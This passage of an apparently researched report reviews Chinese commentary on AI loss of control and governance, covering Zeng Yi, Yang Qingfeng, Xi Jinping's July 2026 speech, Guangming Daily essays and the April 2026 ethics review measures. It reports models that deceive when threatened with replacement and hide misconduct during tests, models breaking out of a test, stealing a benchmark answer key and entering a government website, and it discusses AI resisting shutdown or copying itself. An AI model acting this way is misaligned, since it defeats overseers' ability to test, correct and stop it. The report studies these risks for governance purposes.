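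The tool view leads to policies that regulate uses and companies through licences, liability, limits on manipulation and penalties for misuse. Someone who expects agents to resist control will also want restricted permissions, shutdown mechanisms that the agent cannot reach, tests that allow for deception, and a readiness to delay a system that fails them. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, comes close to this second view in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a journal article on how to prevent an AI "Chernobyl". Weng recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy, because responding after the event is no use if the first accident is a catastrophe. Both views support keeping records of what agents do. They differ most over whether a capable system should be on the market before anyone can show that it is controllable.

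### Zeng Yi's warnings outside the newspaper

Zeng Yi, for many years a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and now a professor at Renmin University, is one of China's best-known commentators on this question. Two searches found nothing by Zeng in Guangming Daily. The nearest item is a November 2026 video interview with the newspaper's website, so this report can only compare Zeng's statements in other outlets.

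In May 2023, Zeng told Wenhui Bao that the six-month pause was necessary mostly because of how people were behaving. Companies were racing to build large models and few of them discussed how to prevent harm, while generative AI could turn a potential risk into an actual one within weeks. Zeng doubted that six months would be enough, but thought it better than no preparation. At the time, Zeng saw AI as an information-processing tool that only seemed intelligent. Because it had no real understanding and could not bear responsibility, Zeng thought it a mistake to let it replace human decision-makers.

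In January 2026 People's Daily printed a conversation between Zeng and its commentator Peng Fei, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). Peng asked why scientists and public figures had been signing a call to hold off on superintelligence, and why this technology should not follow the usual pattern, in which society learns to manage the risks. Zeng (2026) answered that superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every respect, cannot be compared to any earlier tool because it might have a mind of its own. Zeng saw failed alignment and loss of control as the core risks, and argued that great capability could turn even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values into a catastrophe, and that such a system will inevitably learn from bad human behaviour in online data.

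Zeng expects the usual cycle of attack, defence and evaluation to deal with short-term problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation, but thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably fail for superintelligence. Zeng would prefer a system that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, and wants an international body with real power to coordinate safety. Zeng said it would be better to slow down a little than to lead humanity into irreversible danger.

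Zeng had already speculated about conscious AI years earlier. Zeng still calls AGI a "tool" and describes only superintelligence in terms of life and selfhood. But this distinction is a poor guide to danger. In the same interview, Zeng cites evidence that today's language models deceive people when threatened with replacement and hide misconduct when they detect a test. These models count as tools under Zeng's distinction, yet they already show the behaviour Zeng fears from superintelligence. Fang's explanation, which doesn't require AI to be conscious, fits that evidence better.

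In July 2026 China News Service reported Zeng's proposal to give models self-perception, perspective-taking and empathy, from which moral judgement could develop. Zeng's team has catalogued 176 patterns of negative human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models, which Zeng takes as a sign that many risks have yet to appear. A sense of self might help a model care about others, but it might also give the model a reason to resist being switched off.

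The warning differed by audience. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an English selection from the January conversation, keeps the mention of catastrophic consequences and the advice to slow down, but omits the mention of deceptive models and the sentence that names failed alignment and loss of control as the core risks. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July, Zeng said that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, according to the news site Guancha.

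Four months later, in Guangming Online's interview from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zeng was reassuring. Zeng said research had shown that a model can be made highly safe without any real loss of problem-solving ability, so there is no need to trade off safety against development. Zeng wants governments to offer safety as a public service, by alerting companies to hazards and helping to fix them, and wants countries to notify each other of serious incidents. The website's write-up does not mention loss of control. Zeng may have been answering a different question, about present-day models and the industry that makes them. But in January Zeng had asked for time, and safety work could still slow development even if it does not reduce a model's ability.

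### Yang Qingfeng and the philosophers of technology

The philosopher Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University goes further than any of the newspaper's authors. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, published in late 2025 in China's leading social science journal, Yang rejects the idea that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages in the steady improvement of a tool. Yang compares the development of AI to a rock that has cracked but not yet split. One crack is the change from tool to agent. Another is that a superintelligent agent becomes a knowing subject, a claim Zhang Min denied in Guangming Daily a year later.

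Some Chinese scholars dismiss superintelligence as a new buzzword or a form of entertainment. Yang (2026), in *超级智能与存在论难题的破解*, grants that they have noticed something harmful in how industry promotes the idea through the media, but thinks dwelling on this promotion misdirects the discussion.

Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, reviews several ways to prevent disaster. "Scientist AI" is often thought too idealistic. Superalignment has a sound logical basis but requires the weak to defeat the strong. A third proposal, which remains controversial, is to slow the arrival of superintelligence by feeding models synthetic data until they degrade. A fourth is to weaken the system through distillation, which normally trains a smaller model on a larger one's output.

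Yang's own proposal is that a superintelligence ordered to shut down should take as its supreme principle that humans are ends in themselves and switch itself off, without trying to talk people out of the order or copying itself to survive. This describes the desired behaviour precisely, but getting a machine to hold the principle is the alignment problem again, as with Liu Chao's bargaining. It is also unclear whether obedience follows from the principle. A superintelligence running a country's hospitals might conclude that treating people as ends requires it to stay on. If people want it to obey a shutdown order even when it believes the order is mistaken, they will have to build in that deference separately.

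Yang also led a team that produced a Fudan University report on the risks of superintelligence, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, for the World AI Conference in July 2026. The report lists two other philosophers of technology among its expert advisers, Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Yan Hongxiu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, though advising on it does not commit them to its conclusions. No search of Guangming Daily for the three philosophers' names has been completed, so it is unknown whether they have made the same arguments there, or milder ones.

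## Ethics and global governance after Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech

China set out its position on governing AI internationally in the Global AI Governance Initiative (全球人工智能治理倡议), which Xi announced in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, the country's overseas infrastructure programme. In this non-binding document, China urged governments to put people first, keep AI under human control at all times, test systems and grade them by risk, and set up ethics reviews. It also opposed blocs that obstruct other countries' AI development and supported discussing an international AI body under the United Nations. Some proposals scholars made in Guangming Daily in 2026, such as matching rules to risk, had therefore been official policy for almost three years.

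No Guangming Daily article from the time of the Initiative's launch turned up, so the paper's first reaction is unknown. In September 2026 Liao Fan, who directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, presented the Initiative as the first in a series of "public goods" from China. The later ones include a UN General Assembly resolution and a Chinese plan, both on building AI capacity, and a new international organisation. Liao also treated the Initiative as an ethical standard, citing its principles of putting people and ethics first, but named no government that had acted differently because of it.

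### The speech and its four questions

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech published in English as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. The United States and China had been taking tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, and Beijing wanted to promote its own approach to global AI development.

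Xi asked the audience four questions. How should people live with machines that have begun to think? How can they stay safe when algorithms take part in decisions? How can governance keep up when technology challenges ethics? And how can everyone benefit when the gap between those with AI and those without keeps widening?

He then made four points, which do not correspond to the questions. First, on growth, he encouraged open-source AI and its use across industry. Second, on risk, he said countries should develop laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and should stop stretching the idea of national security to cover AI. Third, he asked that AI respect the diversity of civilisations. Fourth, he said the UN should have an important role and promised help to developing countries.

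Xi gives his shortest answer to the question about thinking machines. He says that AI "should become" a trusted tool of humanity and must always remain under human control. Because this wording doesn't say what AI is now, scholars on either side of the dispute over whether AI is a tool or an agent can quote it. Near the end of the speech, he adds that the faster the technology develops, the more promptly measures against loss of control must be improved. He said this more than six weeks before the Cyberspace Administration warned reporters of "extreme loss-of-control risk".

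Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, AI application centres with six regional groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, began work in Shanghai at the same time. One attendee told Fortune (2026) that the speech could signal to developing countries that China is a reliable partner.

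The Party press began discussing the speech within days. On 22 July, People's Daily Overseas Edition began a series on the four questions. In it, Zhu Konglin, an AI professor in Beijing, argued that the first question is fundamental because thinking machines create the other three problems. In Beijing Daily, Yang Zekun's *构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) sorted Xi's four points under development, security, values and governance. Xue Lan used the same four headings in Guangming Daily in October.

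### Jiang Yong on who decides

Jiang Yong's essay of 11 September borrows heavily from the speech. Jiang quotes Xi by name in some places and uses his phrases without attribution in others, for example when calling AI the shared treasure of humanity or an "accelerator" of the economy. This is normal in Party theory writing, where an author shows agreement by repeating the leader's words.

Jiang bases the essay's argument on passages from Marx. Marx wrote that people apply an "inherent standard" to the things they make. Jiang interprets this standard as value judgement and moral choice, which machines lack. Marx also wrote that nature builds no locomotives or telegraphs, and that these are organs of the human brain made by the human hand. Jiang concludes that AI, however capable, is a tool without self-awareness and has meaning only because it serves human needs.

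Jiang's most definite proposal is that people must make the final decision in court judgments, medical diagnosis and resource allocation, and algorithms may only advise. This was already policy for courts, as the Supreme People's Court had stated in December 2022 that AI may not replace a judge's ruling and that AI output is for reference only. Applying the rule to resource allocation goes further, but Jiang does not say whether that means hospital beds, welfare payments or something else.

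Jiang also argues that ethical principles do little until they become rules that people can apply, check and be held accountable for breaking. Jiang says these rules should define the rights and duties of developers, deployers and users, and cover risk assessment, monitoring and accountability afterwards. Different levels should have different responsibilities, so that rigid management does not stifle innovation. Jiang does not name any agencies, penalties or levels.

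The largest gap is the meaning of "final decision". A doctor who has two minutes to approve each diagnosis keeps the formal power to refuse but may almost never use it. For the rule to have much effect, the doctor would need time to examine the case, access to the evidence, and protection from punishment for overruling the system. Jiang wants education to strengthen critical thinking, which might help but would not give the doctor more time.

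A month earlier, Zheng Qinghua, an engineer and the Party secretary of Tongji University, had similarly argued in the newspaper that value judgements and final responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The first part of his article, *贯通创新、治理和共享 护航人工智能行稳致远* (2026), also argues that a system's best performance in the laboratory shows what is possible, but its worst performance in real conditions determines whether society can adopt it. This reason for human review weakens as systems improve, whereas Jiang's applies even to a perfectly accurate machine. The difference will matter if an AI system comes to make fewer mistakes than the doctors who check it.

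The Party press also carries views of AI that differ from Jiang's. Shen Haien, a law professor writing in Economic Daily, begins *完善治理促进人工智能造福人类* (2026) from the premise that AI is "not an ordinary tool", because it has changed the relationships between people and technology and between technology and rules. Shen is also less worried than Jiang that regulation will stifle innovation, and thinks that companies invest for longer when they know what they are liable for.

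### Ding Yihao on access and risk

In an essay of 20 October in the same column, Ding Yihao tries to answer Xi's third question, about governance keeping up with ethics. Ding draws on official material, including the slogan "people-centred, upward and for good", a quotation from Xi on computing infrastructure, the Third Plenum's call for AI safety supervision, and the description of the UN as the main channel for global rules.

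Ding says more than Jiang about what the state should provide. Small companies, research institutes and poorer regions would get public computing power, data and foundation models (general models that others can adapt). Governments would publish catalogues of open data, and designers would make products that older and disabled people can use. Liao discusses unequal access mainly as a problem between rich and poor countries, but Ding also discusses people who lack the money, equipment or skills to use AI.

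Ding wants strict market-entry rules, constant monitoring and periodic ethics reviews for AI in medicine, finance, education and government. Lower-risk industries would face lighter rules, which regulators would adjust as test results came in. Companies would keep operating records and disclose their systems' limits. The public would take part in writing rules, and governments and companies would have to answer complaints in ways people could verify. That last demand is unusually concrete, though Ding does not explain what people could do about an unsatisfactory answer.

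Ding also does not say who assigns an industry to a risk level, and authors in the same newspaper classify industries differently. Zheng's high-risk examples are medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and public decision-making. Grading risk by industry also works poorly for general-purpose agents, because the same model may write advertisements and operate a company's servers. OpenAI's models broke out during a test, before anyone had put them to work in any industry. Ding's list of ethical risks covers discrimination, privacy, unclear responsibility and unequal development, but not loss of control.

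Internationally, Ding proposes that countries recognise each other's risk categories and assessments, warn each other of dangers, share evidence and settle who has jurisdiction. Ding complains that global AI ethics depends too much on soft documents such as "initiatives" and declarations. China's own 2023 Initiative is such a document, but the essay mentions neither it nor the new organisation in Shanghai. The essay also does not explain how the UN would get the leading AI powers to accept binding rules.

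A third essay in the column, *弥合数智鸿沟 推动人工智能普惠发展* (2026), is about unequal access to AI. Ai Zhiqiang and Zhu Lingling of Huzhou Normal University argue that the gap can be hard to see, because people who have AI may still lose out if algorithms narrow what they know and chatbots weaken their ability to think deeply. Their remedies are mostly for poorer countries: training for policymakers, shared courses and teachers, communications infrastructure and help with local data. They also say that closing the gap should guard against loss of control. More trained regulators might help, but wider access to powerful systems could equally make loss of control harder to prevent.

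### The ethics review measures of April 2026

On 2 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued trial measures on ethics review and services for AI (人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法). The measures set out an AI-specific procedure for the review committees that the Party and State Council had called for in 2022. China Daily's *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026) lists six things for reviewers to examine: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. The measures include general, simplified, expert review and emergency procedures. They also promote services such as risk monitoring, testing and certification, partly to reduce costs for small companies.

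Three kinds of system need a second review by experts:

- systems that combine human and machine and influence people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and models that can mobilise public opinion or shape social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk

The list includes both models that might sway opinion and machines that might injure someone as high-risk cases, so the measures are as broad as the word *anquan*. The measures also classify systems by what they do rather than by industry, which handles general-purpose models better than Ding's scheme does. It is less clear whether an agent in a company's own cybersecurity test would count as a system used where safety is at risk.

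Jiang, Ding and Liao all call for ethics review in Guangming Daily, but none mentions China's existing review measures. Jiang wants strict review of algorithms in tutoring and public services, Ding wants review at every stage from design to updates, and Liao also calls for ethics supervision across borders. Readers could easily conclude that China has no ethics review system. The three may have thought the measures too technical for short essays on a speech by Xi, but they missed a chance to say whether the existing reviews work.

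Lin Shengliang, writing in Chinese Social Sciences Today, does discuss them. Lin welcomes the requirement for complete logs and a traceable chain of responsibility, and thinks the short list of expert reviews avoids burdening harmless products. But Lin also points out that regulators cannot inspect every decision a robot will make, and that ethical guidelines cannot compensate someone it injures. Lin therefore wants legislation that clearly assigns liability, and mentions that scholars and industry have already proposed solutions, including an insurance system for intelligent robots.

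### Foreign incidents and talks with the United States

Xue Lan's article of 15 October is the only one that starts from events. It cites the July break-in at Hugging Face and a recent disclosure by another country's leader that a frontier model had entered a government website, but names no company in either case. Xue writes that the July model stole the answer key to a benchmark, which is a simpler motive than the one METR found. *Guangming Daily*'s *为AI创新系好“第一粒扣子”* uses a more ordinary domestic crime, a police case from Jiaozhou in Shandong about criminals who use AI to "steal" people's faces.

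Xue and Liao name the United States when they discuss cooperation, but not when they criticise it. Xue writes of a technologically leading country that deregulates at home, restricts exports and sells complete AI systems abroad to lock other countries into its camp. Xi and President Trump agreed in May to hold government talks on AI, which took place in mid-September. Liao wants the two countries to define their bottom lines and manage their differences. Neither author says which dangerous capabilities the talks should cover.

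Liao suggests learning from the nuclear non-proliferation system to address misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. The analogy is awkward because anyone can copy an open-source model, so inspectors can't account for models as they do for uranium. Liao names open-source models as one way that terrorists obtain AI, while Xi and Xue promote them as help for poorer countries. The nuclear treaty also lets five states keep weapons that it forbids to others, which is close to the technological privilege that Liao objects to in AI. Borrowing only narrower measures, such as shared warnings about dangerous uses, would avoid most of these problems.

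Xi's speech mentions "endogenous and derived" risks (内生和衍生风险) without defining them, and the terms can be read in more than one way. Liao pairs endogenous faults with "spillover" risks, meaning misuse, which points towards cooperation between police forces and regulators. Fang Binxing, in the November talk that Guangming Online reported, uses "derived" for agents that exceed their authority, which points towards limits on the agents themselves.

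Xue says none of the existing international mechanisms has produced satisfactory results, and recommends starting with mutual recognition of safety tests. Mutual recognition would need more trust than now exists. The Cyberspace Administration's list of AI risks in September included "technological hegemony", and 央视新闻 quoted an agency official accusing unnamed countries of publishing false test reports to smear foreign models. Laboratories in both countries could begin by testing the same model and comparing results, without either side having to accept the other's conclusions.

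### The discussion in People's Daily

Some months before Xi's speech, People's Daily printed a conversation between Xue, Tang Shiqi of Peking University and Song Guoyou of Fudan University. An English version is available from Tracking People's Daily as *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance*. Much of it could have appeared in Guangming Daily. The three want people-centred AI, a leading role for the UN and help for developing countries; they condemn technological blockades, and Tang insists that AI can only be a tool.

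They are more doubtful about whether any of this will happen. Xue says that the leading AI countries compete rather than cooperate, and that overlapping institutions have created a "maze of rules". Song observes that some less developed countries show little enthusiasm because AI has hardly affected them yet. Zhang Xiao of the China Internet Network Information Center claimed in the same newspaper after the speech that developing countries have responded widely and actively to China's proposals (*和衷共济完善人工智能全球治理*, 2026). Song and Zhang could both be right if governments welcome training and equipment but have little interest in negotiating rules.

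The scholars in People's Daily also worry about private companies. Tang points out that decision-makers increasingly rely on AI for information, but companies control the models and may not supply that information fully or objectively. Song says that large AI companies are wary of a system led by governments. In Guangming Daily, Ding assigns duties to companies and Liao criticises foreign platforms, but neither discusses what happens when officials depend on a company's model. Jiang's rule about final decisions would not solve that problem, since an official can make the decision personally and still have seen only the information the model provided.

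Theyardstick column 学思践悟 stands out in Guangming Daily. In it, Jiang and Ding turn Xi's questions into short arguments about ethics and domestic policy. The newspaper's writing on international institutions closely resembles that in People's Daily, partly because Xue has written for both. Xue gave People's Daily an interview on AI and human agency in late July, which Pekingnology translated, and co-wrote *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (2026) for its theory page in August.

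Xue's emphasis differs more between China and abroad. On 30 April Xue spoke in Washington at a meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired. Chinese and American scholars issued a joint warning there, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) reported in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges*. In Guangming Daily that October, Xue listed loss of control, malicious use and misuse as common concerns of all countries, but did not mention a threat to humanity's existence.
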